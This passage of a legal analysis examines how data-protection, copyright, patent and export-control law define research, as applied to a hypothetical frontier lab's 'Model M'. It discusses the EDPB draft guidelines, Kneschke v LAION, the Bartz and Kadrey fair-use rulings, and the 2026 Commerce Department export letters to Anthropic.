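| Objective | Disputed, since the main aim is a better product | Met, since the team wants to inform other people |
| Contribution | Often met, since training can produce new methods | Met if the findings add something |

Verifiability and objective distinguish the two uses best. Method and contribution barely distinguish them, because training a frontier model is careful and often novel work. Independence could count against the bias study too. Anthropic cut parts of METR's report on its research, which shows that a company's commercial interests can limit what even outside evaluators publish, and employees are in a weaker position than METR was.

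The objective factor is less decisive for frontier labs than it was for the retailer, which failed because its aim was purely commercial. Many people at the labs sincerely believe that better models will benefit society, and an official would have trouble disproving that. An official could more easily check whether a lab had published anything that other scientists could use, so in practice a great deal may depend on publication. A lab might publish a long technical report about its next model and claim that the whole training run was research. The claim's success would probably depend on how much the report left out as a trade secret.

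The bias study is still research if it also improves the product. The lab may use the paper's findings to correct the assistant's career advice, just as the start-up may use them. Retraining the assistant directly on the chats that the researchers selected and labelled is different, because it reuses the personal data for a new purpose. Under the draft, the lab would have to check that this purpose was compatible.

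The separation is harder to maintain if the experiment produces a model. The researchers might train a version of the assistant on the chats to see whether a new technique removes the bias, and the company might then decide to sell that version. The training had a scientific purpose, but it produced a product that may have memorised some of the chats. None of the draft's examples of research covers this case. A cautious regulator would probably treat the sale as a new purpose if the model still contained personal data, and would want to know whether the company had planned the sale from the start.

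### Objections to the draft

One objection is that the board has narrowed a concept that should be read broadly under Recital 159 and that includes privately funded research. In industry, managers usually choose the problem, and employees often need permission to publish. Such work would fall short on independence and perhaps on verifiability, so a company would have to defend it as an exception, although the recital treats it as a normal case.

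The EDPB can reply that its factors are indicators, that it allows for trade secrets and that a project can qualify without meeting all six. This is fair in principle, but the EDPB is less flexible in its own summary, where a checklist instructs organisations to document how their project meets the "six key criteria". Company lawyers are likely to treat the factors as criteria to be met. However, a reading broad enough to cover all corporate development would relax people's rights for work that may never add to public knowledge.

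The other objection is that the draft doesn't settle the most important question for frontier labs, which is whether training a general-purpose model counts as scientific research. The EDPB's examples of what does and doesn't count include a drug trial, a start-up's bias study, a retailer's sales analysis, a database of school records and a survey panel. None of them involves training such a model. The start-up works on generative AI, but the example covers only its bias project. The board's earlier opinion on AI models, from December 2024, accepted that legitimate interest could be a legal basis for training but didn't settle whether training is scientific research.

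The second objection seems stronger. A company with an unusual research project can at least work through the factors, but a frontier lab that does so for a training run gets the mixed result in the table above and no indication of which factors should prevail.

### The UK's definition

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament added a definition of scientific research to it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The definition covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether commercial or not. Technological development is included if it meets the same test. Only public health studies must also be in the public interest, and the definition doesn't mention independence or publication.

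Model M's lab would have a better argument in the UK than in Ireland. Its training runs are systematic and produce new technical knowledge, and under the UK definition the lab would not have to show that it shared that knowledge. But the Act settles only that commercial research can qualify. A regulator or court would still have to decide whether a particular training run could reasonably be described as scientific, and could well conclude that most of it was engineering.

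### A definition for the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus, which has already amended the AI Act, includes a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. The Commission's proposal, made in November 2025, would define scientific research in the regulation itself. The definition, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), covers "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research could serve a commercial interest, but it would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in novel ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards.

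This definition covers three of the board's six factors (ethics, objective and contribution) but omits method, verifiability and independence. The omission of verifiability matters most for a frontier lab, because that is the factor a secret training run most clearly fails. The lab would still have to argue that it aimed to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, but the definition would not require it to share its results.

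The governments of the member states negotiate the proposal in the Council of the EU. In March 2026 *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council compromise text that appeared to have dropped the definition. After the board published its guidelines in April, the Council's presidency proposed a new definition based on principles much like the board's, including independence, systematic method and verifiable results.

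The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, also treated these principles as relevant. It mentioned publication as one way to be transparent, subject to trade secrets. It accepted that private companies can do scientific research, but organisations would have to justify calling their work that case by case. This is closer to the board's approach than to the Commission's, so it would give Model M's lab little new help with the training run.

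Governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November, welcomed the progress in the Council's mandate but asked for changes. Science Europe wants the law to define research by its nature and methods, whatever its expected application, and to include exploratory work and replication of earlier results. That definition would protect scientists who don't know how a finding might be used. It would be less useful for separating a lab's science from its product development, because the two often use the same methods.

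The European Parliament is more divided. Two of its members, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, are jointly responsible for the proposal, and their draft report in June largely kept the Commission's definition. According to Wyber, they have since proposed opposing definitions. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development. Kaljurand's would remove the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Other members want no definition because they fear one would weaken data protection.

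Several amendments address the question the board left open. Some would confirm that developing, training and testing AI can be scientific research if it meets the general conditions. Others, from parties on the far left and far right, would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI. Wyber, writing on behalf of an organisation that represents researchers, universities and libraries, objects that an exclusion would conflict with the EU's efforts to recruit AI scientists. That is a good argument against excluding all AI development, since academics train models too, but it doesn't show that a company's flagship model should qualify.

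The Council and Parliament cannot begin negotiating a final text until Parliament has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Parliament expected to reach one in February 2027. Until then, readers of the GDPR have only Recital 159 and the board's draft for guidance.

The Omnibus could also make the definition less important to frontier labs. Under the Council of the EU's position, Rudl reported, companies could train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, and people would keep a right to object. A lab that used this route wouldn't need to call its training research, but it would still face limits on sensitive data. The Council's June draft allowed small amounts of sensitive data to remain in training data despite a developer's efforts to remove them, but it didn't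 extend this allowance to sensitive data that people gave directly to a system in use, such as an account of an illness typed into a chat.

For users whose chats were used to train Model M, the two routes differ most in how the lab must handle objections. If the lab relies on legitimate interest as the Council proposes, it must respect the right to object. If it could establish that the training was scientific research, it might refuse an objection, but only by showing that the training was necessary for a task in the public interest.

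## Exemption for research organisations: copyright and patents

The books in Model M's training data raise a different problem from the chats. A novel may contain no personal data, but somebody usually owns the copyright, and a lab can't train a model on it without copying it. EU copyright law exempts some copying for research, depending mainly on who does it. American copyright law has no fixed category for research. American patent law gives more protection to research that may lead to a drug than to research that leads only to knowledge.

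### Two exceptions for text and data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Both let people copy works to analyse them by computer if they have lawful access, for example through a journal subscription or because the owner has put the work on the open web.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
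| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can the rights holder opt out? | No | Yes, but for online works only in machine-readable form |
| Can a contract forbid the copying? | No | Yes |
| How long can the copies be kept? | As long as the research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them |

A newspaper that doesn't want AI companies to mine its articles can reserve its rights under Article 4, and a company then needs a licence. Under Article 3, the newspaper can't stop a university that subscribes to it from mining the articles for scientific research. If a frontier lab qualified under Article 3, it could use material that publishers had withheld from its rivals.

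The EU adopted both exceptions before chatbots became popular, and lawyers still disagree about whether training a model counts as mining. *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) describes the view that it does as largely accepted. But in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics that its models had memorised. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Bavarian legal database, the ruling allows the copying needed to assemble training data but not the copying that occurs during training. The case has gone to a higher court.

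A year later, an adviser to the EU's highest court took a more permissive view. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) considered a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he discussed those questions anyway. *EuGH-Gutachten* (KIberblick, 2026) reported that he concluded Article 4 normally covers training, but not training on works from obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries, which are large unauthorised collections of books. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

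### What counts as a research organisation

The definition, as Quintais sets it out, has three parts:

1. The organisation is a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that also involves research.
2. It works on a not-for-profit basis, reinvests all its profits in its scientific research, or has a public-interest mission that a member state recognises.
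3. No company with decisive influence over the organisation gets preferential access to its results.

The rule on preferential access is meant to stop a company from controlling an institute, for example through shares or membership, and getting its results before anyone else. It applies only where the company has both influence and preferential access. A company could therefore apparently control an institute that released all its results to everyone at once, or negotiate early access to results without having control. The directive also allows research organisations to partner with businesses and use their technology for the mining.

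Frontier labs fairly clearly fail this definition. A company that sells access to its models would struggle to show that science is its primary goal. A lab that has never made a profit might argue that it puts all its money back into research, but its investors expect to take profits later. OpenAI had a better case while it was purely a nonprofit, but it created a for-profit arm in March 2019, a month before the EU adopted the directive.

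In the UK, the copyright exemption depends on the purpose of the research rather than on who does it. Since 2014, British law has let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. An independent researcher with no institution could use this exemption, but a lab that planned to sell its model could not.

Quintais argues that the definition matters beyond copyright, and it reappears in the EU law that gives outside researchers access to platforms' data. He also thinks that research organisations mining under Article 3 are largely free of duties under the AI Act. That seems too generous because, as Wernick and Meding point out, a university may lose the Act's exemption for science by publishing its model.

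### Kneschke v LAION

The leading case on the definition concerns LAION, a small German non-profit association founded in 2021 that publishes datasets for training AI. Later that year it built one with 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. It started from an existing American list of web addresses, downloaded the pictures and used software to check whether each description fitted. If the description fitted, LAION added it and the picture's address to the dataset, but not the picture itself. One of the downloads was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated access.

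Kneschke sued LAION and lost. In *Urteil vom 27.09.2024* (2024), Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg) defined scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. Assembling data could qualify if the aim was to learn from it later, and LAION had given its dataset to researchers for free. The court considered it irrelevant that companies might also use the dataset, because research by companies is still research, even though the exception doesn't cover it.

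The court also had to decide whether LAION's purpose was commercial. It considered only the activity itself, not how LAION was organised or funded, and found the purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away.

Kneschke tried to show that companies backed LAION. Two LAION members, one of them a co-founder, worked for an AI company that Kneschke said had paid for the dataset. LAION replied that the company had supplied computing power early on but no money. Kneschke also cited a 2021 chat in which a co-founder urged colleagues to hurry because an employee of an AI company had contributed $5,000. The co-founder suggested giving this backer the data even if the public couldn't have it yet. The court left open whether such an offer could amount to preferential access, because Kneschke hadn't shown that the company had decisive influence over LAION.

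Kneschke had the burden of proof, and other rights holders will probably find it as hard to meet as he did. An outsider can look up where an institute's members work but will seldom see the agreements that show who controls its research.

Hamburg's higher regional court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. According to its *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court classed creating the dataset as applied research because LAION had worked methodically and verifiably towards gaining knowledge later. The court also held that Article 4 protected LAION, a question the lower court had left open.

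The two courts disagreed about whether the agency's ban on bots was machine-readable. The regional court was inclined to accept a ban written in ordinary English, because AI can understand ordinary language. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains that the appeal court found the necessary technology didn't exist in 2021. On that reasoning, a company that wasn't a research organisation could also have made the same download lawfully in 2021. The download might be unlawful today, because software now reads such terms easily.

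Kneschke then took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's summary of the dispute, which covers both exceptions. At the hearing in September 2026, Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were poised to refer the case to the EU's highest court. Their decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

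### "Data laundering"

Andy Baio, a technologist and writer, had already made a broader version of Kneschke's complaint in a September 2022 blog post about what he called "AI data laundering". One of his examples was Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had trained partly on about ten million clips that Oxford researchers had collected from the stock-footage company Shutterstock. Another was the image generator Stable Diffusion. Baio wrote that Stability AI, the company behind it, had funded LAION's dataset and supplied computing power to the university researchers who developed the model. In his view, companies were leaving the copying to academics and non-profits, who had a better chance of a legal defence, and then using the results commercially without being accountable for them.

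In the Hamburg case, LAION argued that open datasets also serve science. Anyone can see how it built the dataset and repeat or improve on the work, and by April 2024 other academic works had cited its paper 1,403 times. Openness also helps people find mistakes. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset, and LAION withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. Outsiders could not check a frontier lab's private training data in this way.

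Baio's charge and LAION's answer can both be true, since a doctoral student and a company can use the same dataset. But "laundering" is a poor description of what EU law allows when the dataset is a list of links. Article 3 covers the copies LAION made. A company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them again, and needs Article 4 or a licence to do so.

The word fits better when academics hand over a finished model, because the company then benefits from the training without copying the works itself. The company may still be liable if the model contains copies, as the Munich court found with the memorised lyrics.

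Some publicly funded projects are cautious about relying on Article 3. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) reports on eight interviews with people from seven European initiatives, most of which are building open language models. PLLUM, a consortium of Polish research institutions, could have relied on Article 3 but chose Article 4 because businesses would be able to use its model. SOOFI, a German consortium, switched to Article 4 because of similar doubts. OpenEuroLLM relies on Article 3 but still tries to avoid material whose rightsholders have opted out.

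One interviewee said that this caution would use up a significant part of a project's computing budget, because works with written opt-outs would have to be filtered out. It also means that some of the institutions Article 3 was written for are giving up its main advantage, which is the freedom to use works despite opt-outs. Two courts have allowed LAION to keep that advantage, even though companies can freely use its dataset.

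The interviewees wanted the exception to depend less on who trains a model and more on how they distribute it, so that publicly funded projects could rely on Article 3 if they released their models openly. Without the public funding condition, a large company could claim the exception by releasing a model's weights, even if it expected to profit from the model in other ways.

### Fair use in the United States

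American law has no equivalent of Article 3. The Copyright Act lists research among the purposes for which copying may be fair, but judges still weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of the work the user copied; and the effect on the work's market. Judges apply this test to both universities and companies, and either can win or lose.

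*American Geophysical Union v Texaco* (1994) is the best-known case about copying by a company's scientists. Texaco, an oil company, employed several hundred researchers, and the trial concentrated on one of them, a chemical engineer who had photocopied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*. A federal appeals court in New York held that this wasn't fair use. The judges recognised that he was doing research and that Texaco wasn't selling the copies. But he had made them mainly to keep on file, which served much the same purpose as buying another copy of the journal, and publishers already had a system for licensing photocopies. Texaco's profit motive also counted somewhat against it. The court limited its ruling to systematic copying by an institution and did not decide whether a researcher copying independently could claim fair use. Texaco settled in 1995.

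In June 2025, two judges in San Francisco applied the same four factors to frontier AI, two days apart. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered each use of the books separately. He found that training Claude on them was fair use and highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the originals. He also found that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use. He knew of no decision that accepted wanting to research the facts in a book as an excuse for pirating it when it could have been bought.

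Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta against 13 authors. Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries too, but Chhabria gave the piracy less weight because he considered the downloads together with the training they were for. He was more worried that a model could flood the market with competing books, which he thought would often make training unlawful. Meta won largely because the authors had presented too little evidence of this harm. The ruling left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

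In San Francisco, Chhabria treated Meta's use of the books as commercial even though Meta had released the weights of its Llama models. The company expected generative AI to bring in at least $460 billion over ten years. The Hamburg court had considered LAION's free release enough to make its purpose non-commercial, but Chhabria gave little weight to Meta's.

How the copies were used also explains the difference between Texaco's loss and the labs' partial victories better than who was doing research. Texaco's engineer kept articles to read, as a subscriber would, while the labs used books to build something else. The comparison is disputable because the models may compete with the authors far more than the engineer did with the journal. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that a Munich court applied American law to the music generator Suno in July 2026 and found that its training was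 not fair use, though American judges don't have to follow that ruling.

### Patents and research as a business

A patent owner can object to someone using the invention even in a private laboratory. American judges have recognised a defence for experiments since 1813, but *Madey v Duke University* (2002) shows that it's extremely narrow. The physicist John Madey ran a laser laboratory at Duke and owned patents on some of its equipment. After he fell out with the university and left, Duke kept using the equipment, and he sued.

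Duke argued that it was a non-profit doing academic research. The federal appeals court for patent cases held that this wasn't enough, because the defence covers only work done for amusement, idle curiosity or "strictly philosophical inquiry", not work that furthers an institution's legitimate business. A university's business includes teaching and research, and its projects also help it attract students, staff and grants. The Supreme Court declined to hear Duke's appeal in 2003.

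The case extends the problem of frontier labs to universities. If research is an institution's business, calling an activity research doesn't separate it from business. Google, for example, holds American patents on the transformer, the design behind most language models. If it enforced them, neither Model M's lab nor most university groups could expect much help from the experimental-use defence.

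Many European countries protect research better, but they distinguish between studying an invention and using it as a tool. A company can usually experiment on a patented microscope to find out how it works or to improve it, even for commercial reasons, but it needs permission to use the microscope to study cells.

American law has a much broader exemption for drug research. In 1984 Congress created a safe harbour that protects people from lawsuits when their use of a patented invention is reasonably related to producing information for drug regulators. The main aim was to let makers of generic drugs run the necessary tests before a patent expired.

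*Merck v Integra* (2005) extended this protection to much earlier stages of drug research. The German drug company Merck KGaA had paid scientists at the Scripps Research Institute in California to study compounds that might stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. Integra owned patents on the compounds. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the safe harbour could cover laboratory and animal studies, including studies of compounds that never reached the regulator. The researchers needed a reasonable basis for believing that a compound might work as a drug, and the experiment's results had to be of a kind relevant to an application. Basic research without such a goal remained unprotected.

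The safe harbour therefore reverses the usual preference for pure science by protecting work because it may lead to a product. Its justification is specific to medicine, where a company must experiment before it can lawfully sell anything. Frontier labs face no comparable approval process in the United States, so a similar rule for AI would need another way to distinguish necessary tests from ordinary product development.

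### Model M's training in January

Suppose the lab bought and scanned some of the books for Model M and downloaded the rest from a shadow library. If it did all the copying in California, American law would apply. The lab would have a good argument for training on the bought books, although the authors could still win with strong evidence of market harm. For the downloaded books, it would lose under Alsup's reasoning but have a better chance under Chhabria's. Publishing a paper about Model M in June wouldn't make the copying in January much easier to defend.

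If the Dublin office did the copying, the lab couldn't use Article 3, however scientific the work was. Under Article 4 it would have to leave out books whose copyright owners had validly opted out and, if the Court of Justice agrees with Szpunar, the shadow library's copies. Training in California doesn't entirely avoid these rules, because a lab that sells Model M in the EU needs a policy for respecting opt-outs. A non-binding recital of the AI Act extends that duty to training anywhere in the world.

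The lab might consider funding a non-profit to collect the books. LAION's method would be of little use, since LAION published links to pictures already on the open web, and most books in copyright aren't lawfully available there. Article 3 would let a genuine research organisation copy books for its own analysis, but not publish them or pass them to a company for commercial training.

The chats raise fewer copyright problems because users normally license their own words to the lab through its terms of service. However, users can't license a newspaper article they paste in.

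The university group that studies Model M in September is in a much better position than the lab. To test whether the model has memorised particular books, the group can copy them under Article 3 and compare them with the model's output. It needs lawful access to the books, but it can ignore the publishers' opt-outs and keep the copies so that others can verify the result.

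## Exemption for published research: export controls

The main research exemption in American export law depends on publication. Publishing a paper about Model M therefore matters more under export law than under copyright law, where it does little to help the lab.

Governments restrict exports of "dual-use" items, such as precision machine tools, some chemicals and advanced chips, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations. A seller may need a licence if the item is on a control list and is going to a sensitive destination, or if the buyer might put an item to a dangerous use, even if it is unlisted.

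The regulations also cover technology, which here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company exports technology when it emails a design to Germany. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who explains a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian colleague in the United States has exported it to India, and the employer needs a licence if sending the process to India would require one. American citizens, permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

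Without an exemption for science, a university laboratory in a sensitive field might need a licence before a foreign student could attend a group meeting.

### The fundamental research exclusion

In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was picking up military technology from American universities. They tried to keep some papers out of conferences and some visitors out of laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the loss. In September 1985 President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-189, stating that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required secrecy, the government was to classify the research instead of imposing looser restrictions on it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive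 in 2001, but it is a policy, so statutes override it.

NSDD-189 defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguished this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. A frontier lab does both kinds of work, often on the same model.

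The Export Administration Regulations turn this policy into a rule, the fundamental research exclusion. The current text, most of which dates from 2016, has three main conditions:

1. **Intent to publish.** The researchers must intend to publish the technology or software, and it qualifies only to the extent that they are free to do so. They don't have to have published it yet.
2. **No accepted restriction.** The researchers must not have accepted limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor can briefly review a draft to protect patent rights or to remove proprietary information that it supplied. If the sponsor can veto the findings, the exclusion doesn't apply until the veto ends.
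3. **Results, not every input.** The exclusion covers technology and software that arise during the research or result from it. It doesn't cover technology that somebody gives the researchers so that they can do the work. If a chip company lends a university controlled design data, the university may need a licence to show the data to a foreign student, even if the student's findings will appear in a journal.

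Corporate scientists qualify for the exclusion on the same terms as academics, so a frontier lab can qualify more easily than it can for the EU copyright exception for research organisations. The State Department's separate rules on weapons have a narrower exclusion, which covers only research at accredited American universities and colleges.

A related provision excludes published technology and software from the regulations entirely if the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this provision to the constitutional value of free access to information. There is also a practical reason for it, since a licence requirement can't retrieve something already on the internet.

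### Why a paper without the weights gains only part of the benefit

When Model M's lab publishes its June paper, anyone can discuss the contents with anyone else. The weights, the training code and any methods that the lab left out are still subject to the regulations, even if the lab itself chose to keep them secret and no sponsor or government asked it to. If the paper reports that a new training method halved the model's error rate but doesn't describe the method, the lab's researchers can tell a foreign colleague about the improvement without a licence but may need one to explain the method.

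The exclusion therefore applies piece by piece. It would broadly cover a small experiment that a lab published in full, but it covers little of the same lab's flagship model, because the secret parts are the ones a foreign government would most want to control or acquire.

Technology that is subject to the regulations needs a licence only if the government lists it or imposes a requirement in some other way. For most of the history of large AI models, the government had done neither for their weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

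That classification didn't cover models whose weights were public, so a lab could have avoided it by releasing the weights, the one step that would let a foreign military run the model on its own computers. The EU AI Act creates roughly the opposite incentive, to keep a model private.

### Roth and Fouchier

John Reece Roth was an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee who studied plasma, or ionised gas. A local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, had an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices to control airflow over drone wings. Roth worked on the project through a subcontract with the university. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to technical data from the project. He also took project documents on a trip to China, although a university official had warned him about export controls.

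In 2008, the jury in *United States v Roth* convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting military technical data without a licence. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case later that year.

The appeals court decided *Roth* on grounds other than the fundamental research exclusion, though university lawyers often cite the case as a warning about the exclusion's limits. The charges came under the State Department's weapons rules. The court held that the data counted as military even though the team had not yet tested the devices on a drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of military items. Roth would have had trouble claiming the exclusion anyway, because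 the work was part of a military contract with export restrictions. A frontier lab that accepts such a contract couldn't escape the restrictions by passing part of the work to a university.

The Dutch dispute over bird flu bears more directly on how research is defined. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had studied how the H5N1 virus might become able to spread between mammals, and wanted to publish in the American journal *Science*. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript abroad was an export of dual-use technology. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest, received it in April 2012 and published that June.

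Erasmus MC challenged the licence requirement in court. EU dual-use law exempts "basic scientific research", which it defines as work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The court read the exemption narrowly, reasoning that a broad reading would undermine controls on dangerous technology, and found that Fouchier's work had a practical aim as well as a scientific one.

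In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, reasoning that Erasmus MC had received the licence it asked for and so had no sufficient interest in the case. The court didn't decide whether the work was basic research. The EU replaced its dual-use regulation in 2021 but kept its definition of basic research, so the question is still open.

Under the American rule, Fouchier's firm intention to publish would have counted strongly in his favour. It didn't help him under the European exemption, which depends on the purpose of the work, and the government wanted to require a licence for publication itself. Frontier labs would probably do worse than Fouchier on a test of purpose, since few could deny that their research has a practical aim.

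### The letter of 12 June 2026

Neither exemption played a part in the largest export dispute over AI so far, which concerned two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos 5 because of cybersecurity fears and released Fable 5, a restricted version of it, to the general public that week.

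On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model. The requirement expressly included deemed exports and applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

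Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the order also covered its own foreign employees. It had received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order did not exempt employees who used the model for research. A foreign scientist at Anthropic who wanted to study Fable 5's weaknesses lost access, as did a customer who wanted it to write advertisements. The fundamental research exclusion did not help, because it protects results that researchers intend to publish, and the order restricted a proprietary model. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the company's foreign staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that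 worried the government.

Talks between Anthropic and the government led to a partial easing of the restrictions two weeks later. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. It was therefore harder for Anthropic's foreign employees to lawfully use Fable 5, the less powerful model it had built for the public, than Mythos 5.

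On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

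### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department had not previously used one to cut off every foreigner.

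The letter rested on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A section of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

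The second ground is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. It might have supported a ban on users in the listed countries, or on customers who seemed likely to pass the model on. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it this broadly.

The first ground has no such geographical limit, but the Act requires an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the government had tested them against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

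Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters don't follow the process for ordinary licences (S&P Global, 2026). This describes the department's practice with these letters, but doesn't explain why the department could skip the procedure attached to the statute it cited.

### Whether using a model is an export

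The harder legal problem was how to apply the word "export", because people who use Fable 5 send requests over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the weights or the source code.

BIS had considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions, which are still on its website. In 2009 it concluded that renting out computing power over the internet is not itself an export. In 2011 it applied the same approach to deemed exports, advising that a cloud provider didn't need licences for foreign network administrators merely because customers stored controlled data on its machines. In 2014 it advised that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export either, provided they couldn't download it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, adds that users must not receive any code,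 licence key or controlled technology.

A chatbot fits the 2014 opinion closely, so Lutnick's letter clearly departed from it. The opinions don't bind courts, and an agency can change its position. But software companies had relied on the opinions for years, and the department didn't publicly explain why it treated Fable 5 differently.

The regulations support the same conclusion as the opinions. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and potential access to technology is not a release, according to BIS's account of its 2016 rules as reported in the Harvard Law Review. Even giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, and a user who can only ask the program questions receives less than that.

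Users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. They do this by distillation, which means asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign labs of doing this. Distillation might justify limits on suspicious bulk use, but it's a weak reason to call every question an export. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving someone the program as a deemed export of the code.

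Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government, which is that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. The company plainly releases that answer to the user. This theory would cover only dangerous answers, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block them, which was the point the two sides disputed.

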